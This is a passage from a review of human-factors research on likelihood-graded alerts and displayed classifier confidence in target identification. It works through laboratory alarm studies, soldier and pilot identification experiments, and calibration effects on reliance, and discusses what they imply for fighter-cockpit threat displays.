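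Both signals failed in very dark images. Accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, while the stated confidence dropped by only 3 points and the internal one by 6. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images raised the ECE on dark images from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. As with Shaya's rule about angles, the warning comes from measuring the viewing conditions, not from the classifier.

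Further training can improve stated confidence by the usual measure, ECE. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports cutting it from 0.421 to 0.098 in Qwen3-VL models. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models trained this way and found that their stated confidence followed their reasoning no better than before, and that its connection to what they had seen in the image was especially weak. On a threat display, such a figure could be right on average and still not drop when the image of a particular contact gives little support for the call.

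## Laboratory experiments on alerts graded by likelihood

Kantowitz, Kantowitz and Sorkin (1988), in *Likelihood alarm displays*, proposed the likelihood-graded alert. A monitoring system computes how likely an event is and shows the result through the alert's colour or wording. Operators can then decide, before looking into the event, whether to leave their current task.

Many graded alerts show urgency rather than likelihood. A car's collision warning may change from a caution to an alarm as the time to impact shrinks, whereas the level of a likelihood-graded alert depends on the strength of the evidence. The same evidence that a contact is hostile calls for a faster response at 15 miles than at 80, and one colour scale cannot show both likelihood and urgency clearly. Even the 1988 experiment mixed the two. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006)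 gives the experiment's levels as "possible signal", "likely signal" and "urgent signal".

### One alert split in two

Suppose 100 of 1,000 contacts are hostile, and designers can either use a single alert or split it into high and low levels.

| | Hostile contacts | Harmless contacts | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| High-level alert | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Low-level alert | 30 | 165 | 15% |
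| No alert, in either design | 10 | 720 | 1% |

The split lets the pilot check the most likely threats first, though it detects no additional ones. With single-level alerts, a pilot who has time to check only 75 of the 270, and picks them at random, will find 25 hostile contacts on average. With two levels, the pilot can check the 75 high-level alerts and find 60.

The low-level alerts still include 30 of the 90 detected threats. A pilot who learns that these alerts are usually false and stops checking them will miss 40 of the 100 hostile contacts, including the 10 that trigger no alert. Checking every alert would reduce the misses to 10, but few people keep that up when two alerts in three are false. Repeated false alarms make people respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

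The high level carries the opposite risk. Fifteen of its 75 contacts are harmless, and a pilot who treats "high" as certain will anchor on the wrong answer for all 15.

### Experiments in which grading helped

In the 1988 experiment, four people did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An alert, given by colour or synthetic speech, helped them with the numbers and was either on-off or had four stages, including the silent state. According to Colcombe's summary, the four-stage alert did not affect tracking, but it improved decisions about the numbers when tracking was hard. Four participants are too few to show how general the effect is.

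*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) reports a larger test with numbers similar to those in the worked example. Thirty students tracked a target and managed a simulated resource system while a second screen, at 90 degrees to the first, gave 100 engine alarms in half an hour, 18 of them true. To check an alarm, a student pressed a key and read the oil temperature and pressure. Each student used both an ungraded alarm and a graded version, which gave 16 high-level alarms, 88 percent of them true, and 84 low-level alarms, 5 percent of them true.

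With the single alarm, the students responded to 56 percent of true alarms and 54 percent of false ones, as expected when the two look identical. With the graded version, they responded to 80 percent of true alarms and 27 percent of false ones, which implies that they responded to about 96 percent of high-level alarms and 25 percent of low-level ones. The gain on true alarms was larger when the other tasks were demanding. However, the students knew in advance how reliable each level was, and a pilot facing new enemy equipment would not know this.

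Grading also seems to help more when real events are rare. In another experiment with tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring tasks, grading improved accuracy more when the probability of a malfunction was 10 percent than when it was 90 percent.

Researchers at a laboratory in Berlin have studied the same question with a simulated chemical plant. Participants work out how much of each chemical to order, while an automatic monitor checks containers of the finished product and raises an alert if one seems faulty. Participants then decide whether to "repair" the container. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk summarise an early result in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. With a single type of alarm, which was correct 43 percent of the time, participants responded to about 70 percent of alarms. When the alarm was split into two levels, they responded to 99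 percent of high-level alerts, which were correct 88 percent of the time, and to 31 percent of low-level alerts, which were correct 29 percent of the time.

Half of the 60 people in that experiment could also click to open a picture showing for certain whether the container was faulty. Those with the single alarm checked 92 percent of the alerts. Those with the graded alarm checked 92 percent of the low-level alerts but only 37 percent of the high-level ones, and accepted the rest without looking. They completed more orders than the single-alarm group and made no more mistakes about the containers.

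This saving came from accepting the machine's alerts without checking them, which is the behaviour that remedies for anchoring are meant to prevent. Doing so did little harm in the chemical plant, where only 2 of the 16 high-level alerts were false and the penalty for a needless repair was two points. In the worked example, a pilot who accepted 63 percent of high-level alerts without checking would treat about nine harmless aircraft as hostile.

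### Student pilots with a traffic display

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported two experiments in a setting closer to a cockpit. In each, 12 student pilots steadied a cursor with a joystick while watching a traffic display where a new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. They had to click on any aircraft that would enter the three-mile zone around their own. The two-stage alert was a red border or a voice saying "conflict". The three-stage version added an amber border or the word "traffic" for borderline cases, about half of which were real conflicts.

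The extra level did not improve conflict detection in either experiment. In the first, it raised tracking error by about 7 percent. In the second, which used a lower alert threshold, it made detection less accurate when tracking was difficult.

Colcombe's dissertation includes these two experiments and adds two more, in which pilots did mental arithmetic on headings, altitudes and airspeeds instead of tracking. In the second experiment, pilots took 12.9 seconds to respond to conflicts under the middle-level alert and 9.8 seconds to respond to the same conflicts under the ordinary two-stage alert, measured from when the aircraft appeared. In the third, the times were 10.9 and 7.4 seconds. The differences in the other two experiments were not statistically significant.

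The middle level improved neither the tracking nor the arithmetic, so the pilots may have responded later to doubtful alerts simply because they hesitated. Responding later makes sense if it lets the pilot finish something else.

Colcombe suggests that grading added little because the pilots could always see the traffic and the decision was simple. Someone who can watch two aircraft converge has less need to know how sure the software is. Also, about half of the aircraft were real conflicts, so even the two-stage alert was correct more than 70 percent of the time. The middle level also depended on predicted distance, appearing only when an aircraft would pass at three or four miles, and the pilots found these cases hard to judge by eye.

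A fighter pilot looking at a distant radar contact can see much less of the underlying evidence than these students could. The chemical plant task without the picture may be a better comparison in that respect, although its participants were not pilots and had no aircraft to fly.

### How many levels help

Wiczorek and colleagues next compared systems with two, three and four stages, again counting the all-clear as a stage. Their 44 students each saw 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and could not check the raw data. All three systems raised 68 alerts and differed only in how they divided those alerts into stages.

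| System | Alert colour | Alerts | Share correct | Alerts responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The four-stage group made the fewest wrong decisions and the two-stage group the most. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, while missed faults did not fall significantly. This mixed result may be why *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) lists the experiment among those that found no benefit from grading.

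The scoring helps to explain why a fourth stage reduced errors. People lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so the best policy was to ignore any alert less than 50 percent likely to be correct. Under this policy, the three-stage and four-stage systems both led to 17 wrong decisions about alerts, because amber alerts were correct half the time and led to 9 errors whether people responded to them or not. The fourth stage therefore could not improve the score of someone who already followed this policy with three stages.

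With three stages, people responded to nearly a quarter of the alerts that were correct only 29 percent of the time. This is called probability matching, in which people respond to an alert about as often as it is correct. It produces more errors than always choosing the likelier answer. When the yellow alerts were correct only 18 percent of the time, people ignored almost all of them. The response rates in the table imply about 22 errors with three stages and 18 with four, so the fourth stage seems to have helped mainly by making the low-level alerts easier to dismiss.

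Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that participants treated yellow much like green and most amber alerts like red, as if the system had only two stages. If so, a single alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work as well. The laboratory tested this on another 60 students. The stricter single alarm, which was correct 69 percent of the time, gave higher joint sensitivity than any other system, including the four-stage one. It failed to signal more faults, but people responded to its alarms so consistently that person and system together missed fewer faults than with any other system. The four-stage system still gave higher joint sensitivity than the ordinary single alarm, but the three-stage system's advantage was no longer significant.

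Wickens and Colcombe seem to have found the opposite. Their student pilots did much better in the experiment with the lower threshold, with an average d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89 in the other. But conflicts were so common that even the lower-threshold alert was correct about 70 percent of the time, almost the same as the strict alarm in Berlin. Both results fit the view that people use an alert well when it is usually right. In air combat, where hostile contacts may be rare, a single alert that reliable could miss many of them. In the worked example, raising the threshold until 80 percent of alerts are correct leaves 40 of the 100 hostile contacts without an alert.

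In an older experiment that was closer to combat identification, participants judged shapes as "friend" or "foe" with an aid that showed the probability of a foe in two, four, six or eight categories. With four or more categories, response times for correct and unsure answers followed Hick's law, rising with the logarithm of the number of options. On the harder version of the task, people with two categories had lower sensitivity. On the easier version, those with eight categories were more confident than the other groups but no more accurate than most of them.

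The same participants said "foe" too readily when the aid put the probability of a foe at around 20 percent. This is the opposite of ignoring a low-level alert, and in combat it could mean attacking a friendly aircraft that the system had rated as probably harmless.

### Putting the boundaries where the response should change

Whether people should ignore a low-level alert depends on what each mistake costs. It is worth responding when

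p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

Here p is the probability that the alert is correct, C_needless is the cost of responding to a false alert, and C_missed is the cost of ignoring a true one. When the two costs are equal, as in the chemical plant, the cutoff is 50 percent. Bustamante and Bliss penalised ignored problems more heavily, so their scoring put the cutoff at about 14 percent for someone who always reads the engine data correctly. The probability of being correct was far above this cutoff for their high-level alarms and below it for their low-level ones, so the grading distinguished alarms worth responding to from those better ignored.

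A pilot may respond to an alert just by glancing at another sensor. If missing an enemy is 20 times as bad as a needless glance, a glance is worthwhile whenever the probability of an enemy is above about 5 percent, so every low-level alert in the worked example is worth checking. Firing requires a much higher probability. The students who ignored 33 of 34 yellow alerts responded correctly given how they were scored, but the same habit would be dangerous in a cockpit.

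The pilot therefore has at least three choices: carry on, look or act. A boundary between alert levels is useful only near a point where the best choice changes. Extra levels take longer to interpret without changing what the pilot should do. Two alert levels plus silence may be enough if designers place the boundaries well, though none of these experiments based the boundaries on the consequences of errors in air combat.

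### Whether people use the finer information

In theory, finer grading should still help, because each level lumps together stronger and weaker evidence. Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants with several mathematical models of how a person and an aid could combine their judgments. In the ideal model, each judgment gets a weight in proportion to its sensitivity, and the sensitivity of the team is

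d′_team = √(d′_person² + d′_aid²)

An unbiased aid that is correct 93 percent of the time has a d′ of about 2.95. If the aid's judgments and the person's are independent, a person with a d′ of 1.5, or about 77 percent correct, could use the aid to reach a d′ of 3.3, or about 95 percent correct. In a much less efficient model, the person settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, and the team is correct about 85 percent of the time, which is worse than the aid alone.

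Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, and gave them an aid that was 93 percent reliable. Participants did about equally well when the aid gave only a verdict and when it also estimated the verdict's strength. In both cases, their sensitivity was closest to that predicted by the two least efficient of the seven models. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) then varied how the aid showed the strength of its evidence, using a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words, or words with a graphic. Performance was again similar across these formats.

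Participants in these experiments had only one task and could always see the image, so they didn't need the aid to direct their attention. Grading has helped more where people had to choose what to look at. Bartlett and McCarley cite a search aid that ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale and improved performance over an on-off version, even though there was no second task. Graded alerts may therefore help mainly by directing attention, and a pilot already studying a contact may gain little from them.

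Some of the lost accuracy comes from people relying too little on the aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Their performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not rely on the aid more as it became more useful.

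## Target-identification experiments with a displayed confidence level

Experimenters have used confidence displays to show different quantities: how often an aid is right overall, how likely a particular target is to be hostile, how good the sensor data are, and, in one case, only how much testing the system had had. A result for one of these may not hold for the others.

### Identification aids for soldiers on foot

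Much of the work concerns ground combat, where armies have tried devices that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target and get a reply if the target is friendly. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) asked whether people would accept an aid's errors or reject its correct answers. They showed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, to 91 students and asked them whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked alone or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

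Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance (27 percent against 13 percent), regardless of how reliable the aid was. Under-reliance can still produce more errors in total. If each figure is a share of the occasions on which that error was possible, an aid that is right on 90 of 100 slides gives people 10 chances to accept a wrong answer and 90 to reject a right one. They would then make about 3 errors of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance. Participants had to find soldiers, a task that is easier to score than telling friends from enemies but less like a pilot's problem.

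Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project that came closer to it. The project studied a rifle-mounted laser interrogator that gets a reply from a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. As with the Mark XII on aircraft, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is an enemy.

In the project's first experiment (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), people used a simulated version of this aid to decide whether to shoot. They had trouble estimating how reliable it was. Those who thought it more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but beliefs about reliability did not correlate strongly with reliance. When the experimenters told participants the aid's true reliability, the participants' trust and reliance became appropriate.

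"Appropriate" had an exact meaning here. The team compared each person's response bias with the best possible bias for the situation. In signal detection theory, that is

c_best = (1 / d′) × ln[(P_friend × C_friend) / (P_enemy × C_enemy)]

P_friend and P_enemy are the shares of friends and enemies among the targets that gave no reply. C_friend is the cost of shooting a friend, and C_enemy is the cost of not shooting an enemy. A person whose c is above c_best gives too little weight to the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, and a person whose c is below c_best gives it too much.

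Suppose 80 percent of silent targets are enemies, both errors are equally bad, and the soldier's own eyesight gives a d′ of 2. The best c is then ½ × ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −0.69. If only two-thirds of silent targets are enemies, the best c is −0.35. A soldier who doesn't know the aid's reliability can't tell which value to use. In the first case, a soldier who ignores the aid's silence and keeps c at zero will be right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent at the best c.

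At the best setting, however, the soldier shoots 38 percent of the friends who give no reply, compared with 16 percent when c is zero. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best c rises to exactly zero, and the soldier who seemed to under-rely on the aid was relying on it appropriately. A finding that a display produced appropriate reliance therefore holds only for the weights that the experimenters gave the two errors, and the right weights for a fighter pilot may be very different.

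A second experiment varied how people activated the aid and how it gave its answer. These changes affected how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. Pilots' ratings of trust in a new display are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how they use it.

### Building the reliability into the icon

It works to tell people how reliable an aid is when that reliability is constant. In the air, reliability changes with range, angle and jamming, so the display has to show those changes. Bryant describes a third experiment that tested ways of showing them, and Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published a fuller account in 2011. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a graphical element that breaks up and dims as reliability falls. They also compared an integrated display, which showed identity and reliability in the same element, with one that showed them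 separately.

People who used the mesh had higher sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling friends from enemies, than those who used the pie chart. People who used the integrated versions relied on the aid more appropriately. The integrated mesh, which Neyedli and colleagues recommended, therefore combines both advantages. The mesh probably improved sensitivity because a broken-up symbol looks less convincing, whereas users have to read a pie chart as a proportion and then apply it to the label. Integration probably helped because a person who glances only at a target's identity also sees how reliable that identification is.

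When participants briefly viewed still scenes instead of playing through the simulation, the mesh kept its advantage in sensitivity only at the lower levels of reliability. This makes sense because users have good reason to accept the label whether they see a nearly complete mesh or a nearly full pie chart. The mesh helps in the doubtful cases, where anchoring does the most harm.

However, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) point out in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that drawing uncertainty into the box around a target could make the box harder to see. A faded symbol is easy to overlook on a crowded screen, and a contact of uncertain identity may be the one that most needs a pilot's attention. Designers might avoid this problem by keeping the symbol's outline at full brightness and breaking up only the part that shows identity.

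Earlier work on radar displays also found an advantage for pictures over numbers. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) first found that people could rank degraded or blended friend-and-foe icons by uncertainty. In the main experiment, people identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. The three displays showed degraded icons alone, degraded icons with the probability as a number, and ordinary icons with the number. People did better with the degraded icons alone than with the other displays on some measures, and equally well on the rest.

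A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, mentions what may be the same result: adding written confidence to a symbol that already showed it made target identification worse. The review suggests information overload as a possible reason. The user has to read the number even though it repeats what the icon shows.

Other experiments suggest that format matters less than this. In *Displaying Uncertainty* (2005), people decided which stocks to buy using numerical or non-numerical signs of uncertainty. The format made little difference, but people did better when the signs distinguished more levels of uncertainty. Bartlett and McCarley also found little difference between formats, but people in both studies had no other task. A pilot has to take in a symbol while flying, so a format that needs no reading could have a larger advantage in a cockpit, although none of these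 experiments tested that.

### When seeing the uncertainty makes people readier to fire

Several experiments found that showing people a confidence level, such as "hostile, 60 percent," made them less likely to hold fire and look again, though the hope is that it will do the opposite.

In *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011) used a game in which players defended a city. Players had to decide whether to destroy each approaching object before it arrived, without knowing for certain whether it was a missile, a bird or a plane. One display showed a solid icon of the object's most likely identity. A second showed the same icon but varied its transparency with the uncertainty. A third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. Some players also saw the probability as a number. When players could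 see probabilities, as transparency or as a number, they fired while objects were further from the city and less likely to be missiles.

This may have been sensible. The first display labels an object as a bird when it has a 60 percent chance of being a bird and a 40 percent chance of being a missile, which hides a serious risk. A player who sees the 40 percent may reasonably fire, because losing the city is much worse than wasting a shot on a bird. If the alternative to a missile were an airliner instead of a bird, the same probabilities would be a reason to wait.

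Players did best when they could switch between the displays, and the numbers made little difference to their performance. Switching lets a player use the simple label for most objects and check the probability of a missile for the doubtful ones. Switching also takes time and a free hand, which a pilot may not have.

Experienced operators shifted in the same direction. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues (2014) gave 22 air traffic operators an air-defence task with a few minutes for each decision. One group's display used line thickness to show the accuracy of a sensor reading, a semi-transparent circle to show uncertainty about position, and a value between 0 and 1 to show the quality of the track. The other group worked without these aids.

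The group that saw the uncertainty chose more "hostile" and "suspect" identities, gave targets higher priority, and needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. The display did not increase the time taken or the reported workload, but it did not significantly improve accuracy or change the operators' confidence. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they see uncertainty and safety is at stake. With 22 people in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in accuracy. The display also showed uncertainty about the data, not a classifier's confidence in its call, so the operators still had to work out what a poor track implied about identity.

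Assuming the worst means different things in different jobs. An operator guarding an airspace may most fear missing an attacker, and so treat a doubtful contact as hostile. At least at the "suspect" stage, this requires little more than closer attention. A pilot about to launch a missile may be more afraid of killing a friend. In Bryant and Smith's *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (2009), people played an infantry soldier who had to shoot only enemies, and the experimenters made the appearance or behaviour of one side less predictable. People became markedly more reluctant to shoot when friends could look or act like enemies, and slightly readier to shoot when enemies were unpredictable. Their ability to tell the two apart did not change. No display showed how uncertain the signs were, so the experiment shows only how people react to ambiguity they discover for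 themselves.

Expectations also affect how people identify threats. In another experiment reported by Bryant, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When the instructions warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more hostile people, but they were not significantly better at detecting real ones and made slightly more false alarms. A pilot briefed to expect enemy fighters may similarly read "hostile, 60 percent" as confirmation.

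### A live threat estimate in augmented reality

Gardony and colleagues tested a display that changed as the target approached. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29, after excluding those with problems such as discomfort or drowsiness. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked briskly down a street towards the soldier, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage whether the figure was a friend or an enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Some uniforms had only the friendly or the enemy camouflage pattern, and others blended the two, with one pattern making up 65 or 51 percent of the blend.

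In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure. The other two conditions added an estimate above the box, ranging from "100 percent friendly" to "100 percent enemy", shown either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second. This design was based on hypothetical outcome plots, which show uncertainty as a series of possible values instead of one average, so a very uncertain estimate visibly jumps around. The estimate became more accurate and steadier as the figure came closer.

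The added estimates had little overall effect on errors. Soldiers were wrong about 27 percent of the time with unmixed uniforms and 48 percent with the most ambiguous ones, a rate close to guessing. Their error rate was 40 percent for distant figures and 30 percent for nearer ones.

The estimates seemed to change how soldiers judged distant figures in unmixed uniforms. With only the plain box, soldiers were cautious about saying "enemy", and about 18 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with 38 percent of their "friendly" answers. The share of wrong "enemy" answers was 33 percent with the dots and 39 percent with the bar, while the share of wrong "friendly" answers hardly changed. Soldiers using the estimates thus lost their usual caution about calling someone an enemy and did not get better at recognising friends.

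These figures are imprecise. The plausible range is 6 to 34 percent for the plain box and 20 to 47 percent for the dots, so the two overlap. The published range for the bar does not contain its average and must be a misprint. Gardony and colleagues interpret the pattern as greater trust in the machine when the target is hard to see. But the machine performed worst at long range in this experiment, so greater trust there would not have been reasonable. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average. A walking figure covers perhaps six metres in that time, so the soldiers probably judged many of the distant figures before the estimate had improved much.

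Fighter pilots could face the same combination, because a distant contact gives the pilot little to look at and often gives the classifier little to work with. The pilot is then most inclined to rely on the classifier when its evidence is thin. A jumping confidence bar was supposed to show that the evidence was thin, but the DST Group review found that animated displays of uncertainty generally supported decisions less well than static ones, and someone with three seconds may take in only roughly how full the bar is.

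The experiment cannot show whether the estimates sped up or slowed responses, because a coding error made the response times hard to interpret. The plain box marked the figure without naming a side, so it was not a threat call. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of adding a machine's opinion and its uncertainty. Testing whether the uncertainty weakens an anchor would require another condition in which the display read only "enemy" or "friendly".

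### Aircraft identification at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to that test, with aircraft as the targets. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier run of the same experiment, carried out in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024.

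Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice images with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. The features were partly obscured in the five easier rounds, but still visible enough to tell whose aircraft it was, while a feature was completely hidden in the five harder rounds.

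After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and went straight on. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

In this experiment, "confidence" referred to the adviser's testing and training, not to how sure the adviser was of the image on the screen. A high-confidence adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while a low-confidence one was described as still being tested and trained. This is closer to telling a pilot that a classifier has passed certification than to displaying "hostile, 70 percent".

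Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of high-confidence trials and 4.6 percent of low-confidence ones. Among the civilians, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference in either group. In the full sample of 9,000, people changed their answers significantly more often for high-confidence advisers, so the smaller civilian group may not represent civilians in general.

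The absolute rates are doubtful because the paper gives two sets of them and does not explain the difference. The overall rates are 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians in the text, but 14 and 23 percent in the summary tables. The ratio between the two groups is similar in both sets.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the confidence statement as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Responding to test results is a good habit if the results are informative, but in this experiment they were not, because a well-tested adviser was wrong as often as a barely tested one. The cadets' behaviour shows that they took such a statement into account, which would help them if the manufacturer were honest but could mislead them if it exaggerated.

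For errors, the analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

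The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right and participants could not have followed wrong advice. The last row comes from a statistical model of only the wrong-advice trials, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice score. In that model, over-reliance is about twice the headline rates, and the difference between the groups remains.

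The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The total of 516 is roughly the number of all easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, not only those in which the advice contradicted them. If the advice was correct in half of these rounds, or 258, then 229 "rejections" would mean cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More plausibly, the count includes cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

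The cadets' accuracy on the practice images, 77 percent, allows a rough correction. If their first answers here were as accurate, about 199 of the 258 already agreed with the correct advice. That leaves 59 real disagreements, and the cadets kept their wrong answer in about 30 of them, so under-reliance would be around 50 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the first answers. It would be about 25 percent if 85 percent of them were correct, and about 60 percent if 70 percent were. The published counts are therefore not enough to establish that cadets and civilians under-rely on AI equally, or that under-reliance is more common than over-reliance.

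Under-reliance can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. Cadets did know more about AI than civilians and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, AI knowledge, attitudes to AI and practice scores had no significant effect on following wrong advice. The cadets were also mostly men and all in one country's army. They took the test three years after the civilians, and many people first used AI chatbots in between. Fewer than half of those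 invited took part.

The civilians also had little basis for resisting advice. They got only 52 percent of the practice images right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had little to lose by following an adviser of unknown quality.

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those with a little experience were the most prone to over-rely on it. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The finding suggests that a short introduction to a new classifier could make pilots trust it more than no introduction would. However, the civilians' answers date from 2022, and what counts as a little experience of AI has changed a great deal since.

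Participants always answered before seeing any advice, a safeguard that many threat displays lack. The experiment could not test whether people miss a threat when the system gives no warning, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It used still images, and mistakes had no consequences.

### Scores that are too high or too low

The researchers in the combat identification experiments scripted the aid, so they controlled how well its stated reliability matched its performance. A real classifier's confidence may be too high or too low. We can work out how such errors affect decisions if the pilot follows the simple and sensible rule of accepting the classifier's call when its confidence is higher than the pilot's own chance of being right.

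Suppose a pilot working alone correctly identifies about 75 percent of contacts. The classifier makes 200 calls, half on strong evidence and half on weak evidence. It gets 90 of the 100 strong-evidence calls right and 60 of the 100 weak-evidence calls.

| Display | Confidence shown for strong calls | Confidence shown for weak calls | What the pilot accepts | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
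| Calibrated | 90% | 60% | Strong calls only | 165 |
| Overconfident | 98% | 80% | All calls | 150 |
| Underconfident | 70% | 50% | No calls | 150 |

The pilot working alone would also make 150 correct decisions, so either kind of miscalibration eliminates the classifier's entire benefit. Overconfidence leads the pilot to rely on the classifier too much, and underconfidence leads the pilot to rely on it too little. All three displays rank the calls in the same order, so they would have the same AUROC. But good ranking doesn't help a pilot who compares the displayed confidence with a fixed standard and doesn't know that the scale is miscalibrated.

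In experiments reported in 2024, Li, Yang and colleagues found that miscalibrated confidence made people rely on an AI less appropriately and make worse decisions, and that people had trouble detecting the miscalibration. Telling them about it helped them notice it but did not improve their decisions, because they lost trust in the AI and relied on it too little. A warning that "this system is overconfident" does not include the size of the error. In the example above, a pilot who responded by ignoring the overconfident classifier would still make only 150 correct decisions, so the confidence figures have to be corrected before they are displayed.

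Even accurate confidence scores may not improve the final decision. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence helped people rely on it in the right cases, but did not by itself make the joint human-AI decisions more accurate. To improve accuracy, people also need to know something the AI does not, so they can be right where it is wrong. A pilot who sees a low score has reason to distrust the call, but the score doesn't help the pilot find the correct identity.

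People may also pay little attention to the confidence score for a single case when they already know the model's overall accuracy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which confidence percentages had only limited effects on reliance when people also knew the model's accuracy on test data. It also notes that many people find probabilities hard to interpret. Pilots would normally learn a classifier's general record in training. If they treat every call as "right 85 percent of the time", a display that distinguishes 60 from 95 percent confidence will do little to reduce anchoring on the low-confidence calls.

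Li, Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that people's confidence drifts towards the AI's, which also complicates the pilot's rule. A pilot who is right 75 percent of the time but feels 85 percent sure after working with a high-confidence classifier will override a call correctly marked 80 percent. If the same pilot's confidence instead falls to 55 percent after working with a low-confidence classifier, they will accept a call marked 60 percent over their own better judgment. In both cases the displayed figure is accurate and the pilot follows the rule, but the pilot misjudges their own accuracy.

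## Experiments in which pilots saw the system's confidence

In the 1980s, air forces began planning software that would share a fighter pilot's work as a second crew member would. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) describes the American version, the Pilot's Associate programme of 1985, and similar French, British and German projects. This "electronic crewmember" would often have to give advice based on doubtful evidence, so its designers had to decide how much of that doubt to show the pilot.

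Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, describe two ways an aid could handle uncertainty, both taken from a 1987 paper by Emerson, Reising and Britten-Austin. The aid could attach a probability to each option and let the pilot choose, or it could resolve the uncertainty with prewritten rules and present only the result.

### Passing on the doubt or resolving it

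When the system uses a rule to resolve its uncertainty and shows only "hostile," the pilot has less to read and doesn't have to weigh that uncertainty. Endsley and Kiris cite a 1985 study by Kidd and Cooper in which users of a fault-diagnosis system found numerical probabilities hard to understand.

But when the aid displays only a label, it hides uncertainty that may matter later. Suppose the aid classifies a contact as hostile with 60 percent confidence but displays only "hostile." Five minutes later, a controller mentions that a friendly aircraft in the area has lost its radio. The pilot may not connect the two facts, but would have had a reason to if the display had shown the 60 percent figure. Endsley and Kiris add that pilots used to know which sensor a report came from and how that sensor tended to fail. Software that fuses the data hides this information, and displaying the confidence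 restores part of it.

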